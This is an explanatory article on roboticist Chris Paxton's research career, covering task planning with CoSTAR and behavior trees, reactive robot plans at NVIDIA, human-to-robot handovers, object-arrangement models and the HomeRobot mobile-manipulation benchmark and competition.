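# Chris Paxton: a roboticist's career from Johns Hopkins to Agility Robotics

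## Doctoral research on robot task plans at Johns Hopkins, 2012–2018

Chris Paxton is an American robotics researcher who works on robots that carry out multi-step tasks, such as fetching objects, stacking them or handing them to a person. After a PhD in computer science at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore (2012–2018), Paxton worked at the Seattle robotics laboratory of the chip maker NVIDIA (2018–2022) and at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory (2022–2024). Paxton joined Hello Robot, which makes mobile robots for homes, in 2024 and Agility Robotics, which makes humanoid robots, in 2025. Paxton's doctoral research was on planning and used a good deal of hand-designed structure, but by 2025–2026 Paxton was arguing publicly that data would eventually solve robotics.

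### Plans and policies

To clear a table, a robot might find the cup, grasp it, carry it to the sink and come back for the plate. This is a task plan, an ordered or branching set of actions that leads to a goal. For each action, the robot also needs a path for its joints that avoids collisions, and computing that path is called motion planning. The two problems interact because an order that looks sensible may be physically impossible. For example, the arm might not be able to reach the cup until the plate is gone. Paxton, Raman and colleagues (2017) explain in *Combining Neural Networks and Tree Search for Task and Motion Planning* that the common practice is to settle the list of actions first and then fit motions to it. Solving both problems together is harder because the number of combinations increases rapidly as the task grows.

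Another approach replaces the explicit plan with a policy, a function that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. The policy is usually a neural network, which engineers can train by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward signal) or imitation learning (copying recorded human demonstrations). The basic form of imitation learning is behavioral cloning. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source robot-learning library, describes it as learning p(a|s), the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in situation s. Behavioral cloning needs no hand-written reward, and the robot does less risky exploring than in reinforcement learning. Learning the whole mapping from sensors to motors also spares engineers from designing it by hand, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls notoriously difficult.

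A modular robot program consists of separately designed parts, such as perception, planning and control, with explicit interfaces between them. End-to-end learning trains one model, or several parts jointly, to turn sensor data directly into movement. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a noticeable shift toward end-to-end systems, which large datasets, better simulators and more computing power have made possible, although classical algorithms keep reappearing as fallbacks and safety layers around the learned policies. Paxton's doctoral systems were modular and gradually came to include learned parts.

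Paxton came to the subject through computer vision. According to Paxton's career page, a computer science degree at the University of Maryland, with a minor in neuroscience, overlapped with work on pedestrian detection at the US Army Research Laboratory (2010–2012). Paxton then did a PhD in Gregory Hager's Computational Interaction and Robotics Lab. Paxton's publication list includes some early work unrelated to robots, such as a 2013 paper on the pitfalls of making predictions from electronic medical records and a 2014 warning score for septic shock. The PhD thesis, "Creating Task Plans for Collaborative Robots", starts from the question of how someone who knows a job well, but not robotics, can tell a robot that works alongside people everything it needs to do that job.

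### CoSTAR: from camera to tree

The main system was CoSTAR, the Collaborative System for Task Automation and Recognition. The original version appeared in 2015, with Kelleher Guerin as first author and Paxton as third. In *CoSTAR*, Paxton, Hundt and colleagues (2016) rebuilt it around vision. They intended it for small manufacturers, which can't afford to reprogram an arm for every new product. An ordinary industrial program replays fixed positions relative to the robot's base, so the gripper misses the part if someone puts it down in a different place.

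CoSTAR begins with a depth camera, which records distance as well as color. A classifier picks out the points that belong to objects it has seen in training, and another program fits a 3D model of each object to those points to estimate where the object sits and which way it faces. Each detection becomes a symbol, a name such as "block 2" that stands for an object or a position. A component called Predicator then works out predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the symbols:

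p(I, s₀, …, sₙ) → {true, false}

Here I is the current sensor data and s₀ to sₙ are the symbols involved. An example of a predicate is "Block 2 is to the left of the robot." Users build their plans from such names and relations without seeing the raw sensor data.

To make this dependable, the software rotates every detected object to a standard orientation, because a cube looks the same after a ninety-degree turn but the turn would change the angle of a stored grasp. It also keeps names stable by matching each new detection with the nearest earlier object of the same type. CoSTAR deliberately offers a small vocabulary of LeftOf, RightOf, InFrontOf and a few more, and leaves the rest to the user's knowledge of the job. Other systems relied on ontologies, large catalogs of facts about objects and actions, which the team believed are often incomplete for new problems.

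Symbols and predicates let a user ask for "any block on the right side". The SmartMove operation handles such requests. It finds the detected objects that satisfy the predicates, lists the possible gripper positions for each (a symmetrical object has several), and sends the arm to the one it ranks best. A later version added SmartGrasp, which combines lining up, moving in, closing the gripper and lifting, and SmartRelease, which puts objects down.

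A behavior tree, which is a tree of conditions and actions, coordinates all this by deciding what the robot does next. The root sends out a signal, called a tick, around 60 times per second. The tick travels down the branches, and each node that receives it returns success, failure or running. Leaves act or test something, and the logical nodes above them route the tick. A sequence node runs its children in order and fails as soon as one of them fails. A selector, which *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) calls a fallback, tries its children in order until one succeeds, and so works like an if-statement. A parallel node ticks all its children at once. A repeat node runs its children a set number of times. A reset node passes on its child's result but can first clear the child and let it start again, up to a limit the user sets.

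Suppose a user wants the robot to move one block from the right of the table to the left. A tree made of CoSTAR's parts could look like this:

```
Sequence
├─ Reset (up to 3 times)
│   └─ Sequence
│       ├─ Parallel: move arm to home position / open gripper
│       ├─ DetectObjects
│       ├─ SmartGrasp: any block right of the robot
│       └─ KnowledgeTest: does the gripper hold a block?
└─ SmartRelease: drop position on the left
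```

On the first pass, the arm moves to its home position, out of the camera's view, and DetectObjects finds two blocks. SmartGrasp tries to pick up the closer one. It returns "running" while the arm moves and then "success", because the arm completed every motion. But the block has slipped out of the fingers, so KnowledgeTest's predicate is false. It returns failure, and the inner sequence fails too. The reset node then restarts the inner sequence instead of letting the failure reach the root and end the plan. The arm moves out of the way again, the camera records the block's new position, the second grasp holds, and the tick reaches SmartRelease. The plan recovers because a person foresaw the failure and put a test and a retry in the right place; the software does not work out why the first grasp failed.

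*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) still uses behavior trees and explains their appeal over state machines. A state machine continues from its previous state, but a behavior tree starts again at the root on every tick, so the robot can jump to a very different part of the tree without anyone having defined that transition.

### The KUKA Innovation Award

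In 2016 Paxton led CoSTAR, the Johns Hopkins entry in an annual competition run by the German robot maker KUKA. KUKA (2016) asked applicants to make a general production helper out of its flexFELLOW, a lightweight arm on a cart that workers can push into place. Twenty-five teams applied, and the six finalists had half a year with the hardware before showing their results that April at Hannover Messe, an industrial trade fair. CoSTAR won the 20,000-euro prize. On its award page, KUKA described the aim as a break with "linear plans for specific tasks". Paxton's teammates were Guerin, Felix Jonathan, Matt Sheckells, Chi Li and Andrew Hundt, and their advisers were Hager and Marin Kobilarov.

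At the fair, the team mainly showed how quickly they could program tasks with CoSTAR. They built each demonstration in about half an hour. The tasks were bending wire, sanding and polishing, and assembling a structure with a person who gestured for the next block. By Paxton's account, the organizers needed a robot to present a prize at a ceremony on the first day, and CoSTAR was the only system in the hall that anyone could reprogram in time. The robot bent wire without using vision, because the wires were too small for the object detector. In a separate test, a UR5, a common industrial arm from Universal Robots, assembled a small structure in all 10 trials, though in one it approached a block at a bad angle and succeeded only because closing the gripper corrected the alignment.

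### Thirty-five students and four versions

The developers had written those plans themselves, so the demonstrations did not show whether anyone else could. Paxton, Jonathan, Hundt and Hager studied that question with Bilge Mutlu of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and published two papers on it. *User Experience of the CoSTAR System for Instruction of Collaborative Robots* (2017) reports a pilot with five participants, and *Evaluating Methods for End-User Creation of Robot Task Plans* (2018) reports the full study with 35. The two are easy to confuse because they share an ethics protocol and use nearly the same tasks, but the team changed the procedure in between. Pilot participants watched a demonstration and then received a ready-made tree before each task, which they disliked. In the full study, participants practiced first and kept their own trees.

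The researchers recruited 40 people but excluded three who had no technical background and two whose sessions had problems with the perception system. Excluding those two sessions may make the versions that depend on vision look better than they were. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of CoSTAR, all with the same tree editor. After 15 minutes of training, participants did three tasks of up to 15 minutes each. Task A was to move two blocks from right to left. Task B repeated this with one block in a new place and an obstacle closer by, and task C added a connecting piece to place on top of a block. Participants earned a point for each part they moved, lost one for knocking over the obstacle, and gained up to two for speed.

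| Version | What it offered | Users | Finished A | Finished B | Total score | Usability (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Fixed positions, no vision | 9 | 88.9% | 66.7% | 7.15 | 73.8 |
| Motion Planning | Vision used only to avoid collisions | 9 | 100% | 88.9% | 6.58 | 74.2 |
| Relative Motion | Positions relative to a particular object | 8 | 71.4% | 62.5% | 5.56 | 69.5 |
| SmartMove | Requests such as "any block on the right" | 9 | 100% | 100% | 8.31 | 75.3 |

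SmartMove did best. Of the other three versions, the blind one had a higher total score than the two that added vision or planning without SmartMove's abstraction. The added capability did not help users of those two, who often could not predict what the robot would do; one Relative Motion user said that it "spazzed out". Users of the blind version found the robot predictable but tedious, since they had to replace positions one by one when the scene changed.

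Even SmartMove confused people, mainly about what the robot would carry over to a new case. Many thought, wrongly, that they had to reteach the grasp for every block, and it was unclear to them that they did have to teach every new drop position. In the earlier pilot, the software could also number the same block differently with each detection, so anyone who linked a number to a place got strange results, and the motion planner rejected goals too close to the table or to an object. The pilot's one SmartMove user cut the working time from 11 minutes on the first task to just over three on the second, but still rated the system's usability at 67.5, lower than either user of the blind version did. In the full study, users no longer rated SmartMove lower for usability.

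SmartMove's advantage on task B was statistically significant against Motion Planning (p = 0.0096) and Relative Motion (p = 0.0079) at the team's corrected threshold of 0.0167, but narrowly missed that threshold against Simple (p = 0.0207). The researchers also reran participants' saved trees in altered scenes. With extra obstacles, SmartMove trees averaged 1.65 points, compared with 0.43 for Motion Planning (p = 0.029). With the objects moved, they averaged 2.25, compared with 1.5 for Relative Motion (p = 0.056). Neither result meets the corrected threshold. The claim that SmartMove plans transfer better is plausible, because such a plan can choose another block or grasp, but groups of eight or nine are too small to settle it.

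Paxton and colleagues chose students as stand-ins for skilled factory workers with technical training. Although the 35 students were called "novices," 15 were studying computer science and four robotics, and on average they rated their familiarity with programming at 5.6 out of 7. The overall usability score was 73.4, a little above the 71.4 typical of a "good" system. It is unknown how a machinist who has never programmed would have scored it.

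### Letting the robot search

A CoSTAR plan adapts only in ways that the person who wrote it thought of. In the other half of his doctorate, Paxton tried to have the robot find the order of actions itself, using skills it had learned. In *Do What I Want, Not What I Did* (2016), written with Jonathan, Kobilarov and Hager, he used a planner to combine skills learned from expert demonstrations into sequences that built structures out of magnetic blocks. The planner sampled possible motions for each action, scored them against the learned skill, and took more of its later samples for the actions that had produced valid motions.

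Paxton worked on planning for autonomous vehicles as a research engineer at the car company Zoox in 2016–2017, and the 2017 paper on neural networks and tree search came out of his time there. Its title page lists Zoox addresses for Paxton, Vasumathi Raman and Kobilarov, and Zoox partially supported the work, according to Paxton's publication list.

The problem was to get a simulated car through a four-way stop in traffic. Paxton and colleagues divided driving into eight options, among them following, passing, stopping, waiting and changing lanes. They used reinforcement learning to train small neural networks, with a single hidden layer of 32 units, as the policies that carry the options out by setting acceleration and steering. Another network learned which option tends to pay off in which situation. At driving time a tree search tries out sequences of options in simulation, up to ten seconds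 ahead, and follows the branch with the highest value of

Q(s, o) = Q*(s, o) + C · P(s, o) / (1 + N(s, o))

Q* is the average result so far of choosing option o in situation s, P is the trained network's score for that option, N is the number of times the search has already tried it, and C is a constant. The search tries options with high network scores early, but an option's bonus shrinks with every visit, so the choice eventually depends on the simulated results. The search also checks each simulated drive against traffic rules written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time. One rule is that a car in the stop region stays there until it has stopped. If a branch breaks a rule, the search ends it there with a penalty.

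The team tested this on 100 random scenes with up to five other cars, then added a stopped car in the road ahead. Without the stopped car, neither the full method nor a set of hand-written driving rules had any failures. With the stopped car, the full method failed in three of the 100 scenes, the search with learned options but a hand-set order of preference in 11, and the hand-written rules in 19. A single network trained to drive without options or search failed in 45 scenes with 32 units and in 33 with 256 units. In the full method's three failures, the car was trapped from the start, with a stopped vehicle ahead and another keeping pace in the next lane.

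This is good evidence for structure at that scale, with small networks and about twelve hours of training on one graphics card. It provides little evidence about large networks trained on a great deal of data, and according to the paper, learning the whole task directly would need much more data. The other cars all followed the same rules, so they behaved far more regularly than real traffic. People still had to choose the options and input features by hand.

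Tree search requires predicting the result of each action. The driving planner used a simulator for this, but a robot facing an unfamiliar table has none. In *Visual Robot Task Planning*, Paxton, Barnoy and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict these results as images. An encoder compresses the camera image into a small grid of numbers, h. A transform function T(h₀, h, a) then predicts the grid that would follow a high-level action a, such as "lift the green block". It also uses h₀, the grid from the start of the task, in case something has since gone out of sight. A decoder turns the predicted grid back into an image that a person can look at. Other networks estimate how likely the task is to succeed from that state and which actions can come next, and the search runs over these predicted states.

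The training data for block stacking came from 6,020 simulated attempts. Slightly more than half were failures, deliberately included because the model has to recognize bad outcomes as well as good ones. Errors build up when each prediction is based on the previous one. When the network was trained on single steps, a separate classifier could identify the action just taken from the image predicted after two steps in 74.3% of successful examples. Training on two linked steps raised this to 84.5%, and rewarding images from which the classifier could identify the action raised it to 94.3%.

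In a small test of ten new stacking scenes, the search found a plan in eight. In the other two, it predicted that every option it tried would fail because the blocks were too close to an obstacle, and it could show the images that led to this prediction. The group also trained the network on real video of surgical suturing, where it predicted the position of the instruments after the next gesture, though sometimes incorrectly.

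In *Thesis Abstract*, Paxton (2018) presents the two halves of the doctorate as one argument, that combining low-level motion policies with high-level task planning gives robots "some measure of common sense". Paxton defended the thesis in the spring of 2018. Testing the picture-based planner on a real robot remained future work.

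## Reactive planning and object arrangement at NVIDIA's Seattle lab, 2018–2022

In 2018 Paxton moved to Seattle to join NVIDIA's first robotics laboratory, which the company was just setting up. Paxton lists three posts there: postdoc (2018–2019), research scientist (2019–2020) and senior research scientist (2020–2022). According to VentureBeat's *Nvidia opens robotics research lab in Seattle* (2019), the lab officially opened in November 2018 and moved to its permanent site the following January. Its director, Dieter Fox, a computer science professor at the nearby University of Washington, told the university's Allen School (2019) that the eventual aim was a robot "that can cook a meal with you".

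Fox thought robotics had concentrated on small, separate projects. He wanted to build whole systems, so the first test scenario was a working kitchen. According to NVIDIA, the kitchen robot combined several existing components. PoseCNN, a neural network, estimated the position and orientation of known objects. DART, a tracking program, used depth cameras to follow objects, drawers and the robot itself. Riemannian motion policies turned this information into smooth movements that adjusted as the target moved. The robot needed 3D models of the relevant objects and cabinets, which Paxton's later work at the lab did not require.

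### Rechecking the plan at every step

In a kitchen, a can may slip out of the gripper or somebody may shut a drawer that the robot has just opened. With CoSTAR, users had to build in the recovery themselves. Paxton, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Robot Task Plans as Robust Logical-Dynamical Systems*, looked for a way to get the recovery without programming it separately. They describe each action, which they call an operator, by four things:

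o = (L_P, L_R, L_E, π)

L_P is the entry condition, which must be true for the action to start. L_R is the run condition, which must stay true for it to continue. L_E is the action's intended effect, and π is the policy that moves the arm. In a valid chain, the effect of each action satisfies the entry condition of the next.

The robot does not keep its place in the list. Between 10 and 30 times a second, it works out which conditions are true, starts at the end of the plan, and goes backward until it finds an action that it may run. An action close to the goal therefore takes priority over an earlier one. Here is how a plan for putting a can in a drawer could look, with the actions in the order in which the robot checks them:

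| Check | Action | Entry condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Close the drawer | The can is in the drawer and the hand is empty |
| 2 | Place the can in the drawer | The drawer is open and the hand holds the can |
| 3 | Close the gripper | The drawer is open and the fingers are around the can |
| 4 | Move the fingers around the can | The drawer is open and the hand is lined up with the can |
| 5 | Approach the can | The drawer is open |
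| 6 | Open the drawer | The hand is empty |
| 7 | Put the can down | None |

If somebody pushes the can along the counter while the robot's fingers are around it, the first four actions no longer apply on the next check: the can is neither in the drawer nor in the hand, the fingers aren't around it, and the hand isn't lined up with its new position. The fifth action does apply, so the robot approaches the can again, without anyone having written a rule for pushed cans. If somebody shuts the drawer while the robot is holding the can, only the last action applies, so the robot puts the can down and then opens the drawer. If somebody drops the can into the drawer, the robot goes straight to closing the drawer.

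A robot running a fixed plan in order would do badly in all three cases. It looks only at the current action and the next one, so when the can moves away, neither applies and the plan fails.

If the hand must be well aligned before the fingers move in, a little sensor noise could make the robot switch back and forth between approaching and moving in. The separate, looser run condition prevents this by letting the robot finish the attempt.

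Some of an action's conditions come from the rest of the plan. Picking up a can doesn't normally require an open drawer, but here it does, because the robot will need the drawer later and can't open it with a full hand. An algorithm works backward from the goal and adds these requirements to earlier actions. People still have to define the basic conditions and policies, and the robot recovers properly only if it perceives the conditions correctly.

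The team also proved that such a chain eventually reaches its goal. If each of N actions achieves its effect with probability at least p, the expected number of transitions between actions is at most

E[T] ≤ N / pᴺ

With five actions that each work 90% of the time, the bound is about 8.5 transitions, compared with five if nothing goes wrong. The bound is pessimistic in assuming that every failure sends the robot back to the start. But it also assumes that p stays above zero, which would not hold if a person shut the drawer every time.

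In the simulated kitchen, a robot had to put a can of Spam, a sugar box or a can of tomato soup into one of two drawers. The team ran ten trials. For the tests with interference, they paused the simulation five seconds after the robot first opened the drawer, then closed the drawer by a random amount.

| Method | Success | Mean time | Success with interference | Mean time with interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
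| Fixed plan | 60% | 56.1 s | 0% | – |
| Fixed plan, with a new plan when stuck | 100% | 56.7 s | 100% | 83.8 s |
| Reactive plan | 100% | 52.2 s | 100% | 78.5 s |

The first row contains an error, since the accompanying text gives 60% as the failure rate for the fixed plan. Either way, the fixed plan could not cope with a moving drawer. The comparison with replanning is closer, because both methods always succeeded and the time differences of four or five seconds are smaller than the spread between trials. Paxton and colleagues expected replanning to become too slow in more complex settings, but they did not test this.

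They also tried the method on a real Franka Panda arm while a person shoved the drawer shut, pushed the robot's hand and moved the can. The robot backtracked and finished the task, but they report no success rate for these runs.

NVIDIA later included the method in Cortex, a tool for programming robot behavior in its Isaac Sim simulator. In NVIDIA's *Walkthrough* example, an arm stacks four blocks and adapts when the user moves them. NVIDIA has since deprecated Cortex and, in its *Omni Isaac Cortex* documentation, directs users to state machines, behavior trees or task planners.

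### Taking objects from a person's hand

Handovers are a harder test of reactive planning because the person holding the object may move at any moment, and the robot must not grab their fingers. Paxton worked on this with Fox, Wei Yang of NVIDIA, and Maya Cakmak, a human-robot interaction specialist at the University of Washington.

Their first system took small colored blocks from a person's hand. The hand often hides most of the block, so Yang, Paxton and colleagues (2020), in *Human Grasp Classification for Reactive Human-to-Robot Handovers*, classified how the person held the block instead of locating it. A depth camera and a body tracker found the hand, and a neural network used the 3D points around it to assign the hand to one of seven classes. Five were ways of holding a block, such as on an open palm or in a pinch from the side, and two were for empty hands. They trained the network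 on 151,551 images of eight people. For side pinches, the network detected that the hand held something 87.5% of the time, compared with 6.8% for PoseCNN.

Each way of holding the block was matched to a direction from which the robot could take it without getting in the way of the fingers. The planner tried ten variations on that direction and kept those the arm could reach without a collision. The team ran the task with the 2019 method, using conditions such as "the hand is still" and "the hand is over the table". If the person moved too far, the robot stopped and looked for a new grasp. Only the final reach and the closing of the gripper ran without further checks.

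In a controlled comparison, the full system succeeded on every grasp attempt, compared with 66.7% for a version that always approached from the same direction and 80% for one that relied on the body tracker's estimate of the hand's pose. With nine other users, the overall success rate was 73.6%. It was 67.3% when they held the blocks however they liked, 90% after the researchers had shown them the five expected grips, and 67.9% when they then had to count faces in a music video at the same time. Several users complained of pinched fingers. The results suggest that success depended partly on people learning the expected grips.

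The second system, described in *Reactive Human-to-Robot Handovers of Arbitrary Objects* (Yang, Paxton and colleagues, 2020), dropped the fixed list of grips. A network marked which pixels in the color image belonged to the hand. The software then took the 3D points within 20 centimeters of the palm and treated any that weren't part of the hand as the object, so it didn't need a model or name for the object. GraspNet, a neural network from the same lab, then proposed and scored gripper positions.

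If the software generated a new set of grasps for every camera frame, the arm would keep changing its mind. Instead, it shifts each earlier grasp g by up to two centimeters in each direction and accepts the shifted version g′ with probability

r = min(f(g′) / f(g), 1)

where f is GraspNet's quality score for the object as it now appears. A better grasp always replaces the old one, and a slightly worse one sometimes does, which keeps the search from getting stuck. The software then removes every grasp that would collide with the points belonging to the hand. From the rest it prefers grasps close to its previous choice and to the arm's home position, and it checks that the arm has a clear path. The robot moves to a point ten centimeters short of the object, updating this target about ten times a second, and then reaches in.

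The researchers collected 26 household objects from a list of things that people with ALS, a disease that causes progressive paralysis, most need fetched. They tested ten of them with six participants. The average success rate was 81.8%. This is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, so a handover that worked on the second try scores 50%. The robot eventually took all ten objects from every participant without touching their hands. It never missed the newspaper, plate, remote control or towel, but needed two attempts on average for the pen because the camera captured few points on it. In a separate test with three objects, the rate fell to 69% when the person turned the object by up to 90 degrees after the robot had started moving.

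All six participants came from the lab because the pandemic prevented outside recruitment, so they probably knew better than most people how to present an object to a robot. The 81.8% is not directly comparable with the earlier 73.6%, since both the objects and the people were different. The clearer advance is the wider range of objects, which now included soft ones. The computer science bibliography dblp lists two more handover papers by Paxton from 2022, one of them on HandoverSim, a simulated benchmark for comparing handover systems.

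### From an instruction to an arrangement

In all of this work, somebody had already specified the goal, such as a can in a drawer or a block in the gripper. An instruction like "set the table" leaves the robot to work out a position for each object, and a good place for the fork depends on where the plate goes. Earlier systems mostly dealt with relations between two objects, such as "left of". In *StructFormer* (2021), Weiyu Liu of Georgia Tech, Paxton, Fox and Tucker Hermans trained a network to arrange the whole group. Hermans worked at both NVIDIA and the University of Utah.

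StructFormer is a transformer, a type of neural network that interprets each item in a sequence by weighing its relation to the others. Here the items are words and objects. Each object arrives as a point cloud, the set of 3D points that the camera can see on its surface. One part of the network compresses each cloud into a list of numbers, and each word gets a list of its own. An encoder then combines them all, so that its representation of the fork also reflects the plate and the instruction. A decoder predicts the positions one after another:

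p(δ₀, …, δₙ | objects, words) = ∏ p(δᵢ | δ₀, …, δᵢ₋₁, objects, words)

The first prediction, δ₀, is the position and orientation of an invisible frame for the whole structure, here the place setting. Each later δᵢ places one object within that frame, given the objects already placed. For other instructions, a separate network first selects the objects to move, such as everything smaller than the pan.

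For training data, the team built more than 100,000 simulated arrangements from models of 335 objects. They made a finished circle, line, tower or table setting, moved the objects to random places, and reversed the recording. The instructions used terms from a fixed vocabulary, such as "circle, top, right, large", rather than free-form language.

The main baseline placed each object using only its surroundings and the object moved just before it. The researchers told both models which objects to move and tested them in simulation on objects that were not in the training data:

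| Structure | StructFormer | Pairwise baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 66% | 15% |
| Line | 67% | 51% |
| Tower | 29% | 18% |
| Table setting | 63% | 12% |

The gap was widest for circles and table settings, which don't reduce easily to relations between neighbors. On circles, the average position error was 3.5 centimeters for the full model, 5.4 without the encoder, 8.3 without the invisible frame and 11.4 for the pairwise baseline. Towers were hard for every model, partly because the test objects included apples and teapots.

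When StructFormer also had to choose the objects, it succeeded in 58 of 156 scenes (37%), not counting table settings. It picked out every correct object in 61% of those scenes. Liu and colleagues also ran it on a real arm but give no success rate. It often misplaced objects that were largely hidden from the camera, and sometimes the planner found no way to reach the position StructFormer had predicted.

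Paxton had moved to Meta by the time the successor, *StructDiffusion* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2022), appeared in November 2022. It replaced the one-by-one predictions with a diffusion model, which starts with random positions for all the objects and refines them together in small steps. The model produces a variety of candidate arrangements, and a second network ranks them by how likely the objects are to collide. One model handled all four structures, whereas StructFormer had needed a separate one for each, and the average success rate in simulation was about 16 percentage points higher. On a real arm it completed 11 of 21 arrangements, but only four of the 12 table settings, mainly because the robot could not find workable grasps for the cutlery and plates. *LGMCTS* (2023), a paper on a rival method, criticizes both systems for handling only one pattern at a time, which makes it difficult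 to combine a rectangle with a tower, and for sometimes producing goals that a robot cannot carry out.

Engineers now usually build instruction-following robots around vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. But in *Cortex 2.0*, Kumar, LaRocque and colleagues argue that such models are brittle on long tasks because they choose each action without evaluating what might follow.

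## Household robots at Meta and Hello Robot, 2022–2025

In 2022 Paxton left NVIDIA to join FAIR's Embodied AI team, which studied AI systems that act through a real or simulated body. According to Paxton's career page, the aim of the work there was to make robots useful, general-purpose mobile manipulators in homes, meaning robots that can move through a space and handle objects in it. At NVIDIA, Paxton's robots had mostly worked at a table or in a test kitchen.

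At FAIR, Paxton promoted a problem called open-vocabulary mobile manipulation (OVMM). A robot has to fetch any object a person names in ordinary words and put it where they ask, in a home it has never seen. A typical instruction is "Move the cup from the couch to the table." The robot is told that the cup is on a couch, but not where the couch is or how the rooms connect.

### Stretch and the HomeRobot benchmark

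*HomeRobot* (Yenamandra, Khanna and colleagues, 2023) turned OVMM into a benchmark, a standard test for comparing methods. Laboratories had previously used their own robots and rooms, so they could not reproduce one another's results. Paxton is the last-listed author, and the team came from Meta, Georgia Tech, Carnegie Mellon and Simon Fraser University.

The team chose Stretch, a robot made by Hello Robot. It has a wheeled base, a camera on its head, and one arm that slides up and down a mast and telescopes outward. It cost $25,000, which is cheap for a mobile manipulator, and was safe to use around people. More than 40 universities and industry laboratories already had one.

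Half of the benchmark is a simulation. It has 60 furnished homes designed by people, with 38 for training, 12 for validation and 10 for the final test. The team placed 2,535 objects from 129 categories on 21 kinds of furniture. None of the test objects appear in training, and some belong to new categories. The simulator does not model grasping, so an object in view jumps into the gripper when the gripper gets within 80 centimeters of it.

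The other half is a real three-room apartment, where the team ran each method 20 times. The robot had to move objects from five categories used in training, such as cups and stuffed toys, and three that were not: a lemon, a toy drill and a Rubik's cube.

Each run has four stages: find the object, pick it up, find the destination and place the object there. The robot gets partial credit for each stage it completes, but the run counts as a success only if the robot completes all four.

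The team wrote two baselines, simple methods for others to beat. Both run their skills in a fixed order and never return to an earlier one. Both use Detic, a ready-made neural network that outlines named objects in a camera image.

The hand-designed baseline records what Detic finds on a floor map with five-centimeter cells. If it hasn't found the object, it heads for the right kind of furniture, since a couch is easier to spot than a cup. If it hasn't found that either, it goes to the nearest edge of the explored area. To grasp, it looks for a spot near the top of the object with free space on both sides for the fingers. To place, it picks the middle of the largest flat area it finds.

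The learned baseline uses four policies, trained by reinforcement learning, to find the object, line up with it, find the destination and place the object. The navigation policies earned reward for getting closer to the target and, within three meters, for turning toward it. They received a small penalty for every step. During training the simulator gave the policies perfect object labels instead of Detic's.

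The table gives the share of runs that got through each stage.

| Setting | Baseline | Found object | Picked it up | Found destination | Placed it (success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, perfect labels | Hand-designed | 54.1% | 48.5% | 31.5% | 5.1% |
| Simulation, perfect labels | Learned | 66.6% | 61.1% | 50.9% | 14.8% |
| Simulation, Detic | Hand-designed | 28.7% | 15.2% | 5.3% | 0.4% |
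| Simulation, Detic | Learned | 21.7% | 10.2% | 6.2% | 0.4% |
| Real apartment | Hand-designed | 70% | 35% | 30% | 15% |
| Real apartment | Learned | 70% | 45% | 30% | 20% |

The learned policies were clearly better than the hand-designed method when given perfect labels. Both methods almost always failed with Detic's labels, and the learned policies were no longer better at finding objects. Yenamandra and colleagues think Detic's mistakes affected the hand-designed method less because it collects many detections on its map.

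The higher success rates in the real apartment are not comparable with those in simulation, because the apartment was much smaller than the simulated homes and the rules were looser. The robot only had to see an object from within a meter to have "found" it. The learned baseline's lead in the apartment was one extra success in 20 runs.

### Why four fairly good stages make a bad robot

If each stage works 70% of the time and the stages are independent, the chance of completing all four is

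0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

The learned baseline's results in the real apartment come close to this. It found the object in 14 of 20 runs, picked it up in 9 of those 14, found the destination in 6 of those 9, and placed the object in 4 of those 6. Each stage succeeded at least 64% of the time, but the robot completed only 20% of the runs. To complete 80% of them, it would have to succeed at each stage almost 95% of the time.

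A robot can also succeed more often by noticing a failure and trying again. If a stage succeeds 70% of the time, one retry with the same chance of success raises that to 91%, and four such stages in a row succeed about 69% of the time.

### The NeurIPS 2023 competition

Paxton and the HomeRobot team then ran a competition at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. *Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* (Yenamandra, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition. Between July and October 2023, 61 teams entered the simulation round. They submitted their programs as Docker containers, which bundle a program with all the software it needs, so the organizers could run the same code in the simulator and on a Stretch. The final test had 250 runs in unfamiliar homes. The best three teams went on to the real apartment, where each got three runs: moving a cup, a toy animal and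 a toy lemon.

| Entry | Final test, simulation | Public leaderboard, simulation | Real runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniTeam | 10.8% | 6.0% | 1 of 3 |
| Rulai | 3.2% | 1.6% | 0 of 3 |
| KuzHum | 2.4% | 2.8% | 0 of 3 |
| Hand-designed baseline | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1 of 3 |
| Learned baseline | 0.0% | 0.4% | 2 of 3 |

UniTeam, led from Bielefeld University, won with almost no learning. It kept the hand-designed baseline and Detic, and fixed the faults one by one. The baseline often overlooked small objects, so UniTeam lowered the confidence required to detect objects, but raised it for destination furniture. It ignored any "table" at floor level, because Detic sometimes mistook the floor for one. After a collision, it marked the obstacle on the map instead of trying the same movement again. Most importantly, it checked whether the robot was holding the object, and resumed the search if not.

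Rulai also started from the hand-designed baseline. It retrained an object detector on real and simulated pictures and added a routine for freeing a stuck robot.

KuzHum improved the learned baseline by adding a second detector and allowing up to ten attempts to line up with the object. The team had less success with the placing policy. It changed the reward to encourage better placing, and after longer training the policy's reward was higher than ever, but the policy sometimes dropped the object right at the start, so the team had to discard most of that training. The team's report, *HomeRobot Open Vocabulary Mobile Manipulation Challenge 2023 Participant Report (Team KuzHum)* (2024), calls the approach "still far from solving the task".

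UniTeam's lead in simulation is convincing because it came first on both test sets, although its score nearly halved on the public one. The order of the other two teams is doubtful, since it changed between the sets and rests on a handful of successes. Yenamandra and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that the simulation results predicted the real ones. They base the claim on UniTeam's success in the real-world test, but the learned baseline did better than UniTeam there after failing all 250 runs of the final simulated test. Each entry also had only three real runs, which are too few to rank them.

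The organizers' main lesson was that object detectors were essential but not good enough on their own. Detic could assign high confidence to the wrong piece of furniture, so a confidence threshold did not solve the problem. They also concluded that robots must detect and recover from their errors. The best entries did this with hand-written checks, and the organizers suggested that vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, might eventually replace these checks.

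They were less sure about learning. Reinforcement learning had not saved the teams any engineering, because tuning the rewards was so difficult. Several teams said they had run out of time to make it work. The organizers recommended that future competitions keep the containers and test in several real homes instead of one.

### OK-Robot: ready-made models in real homes

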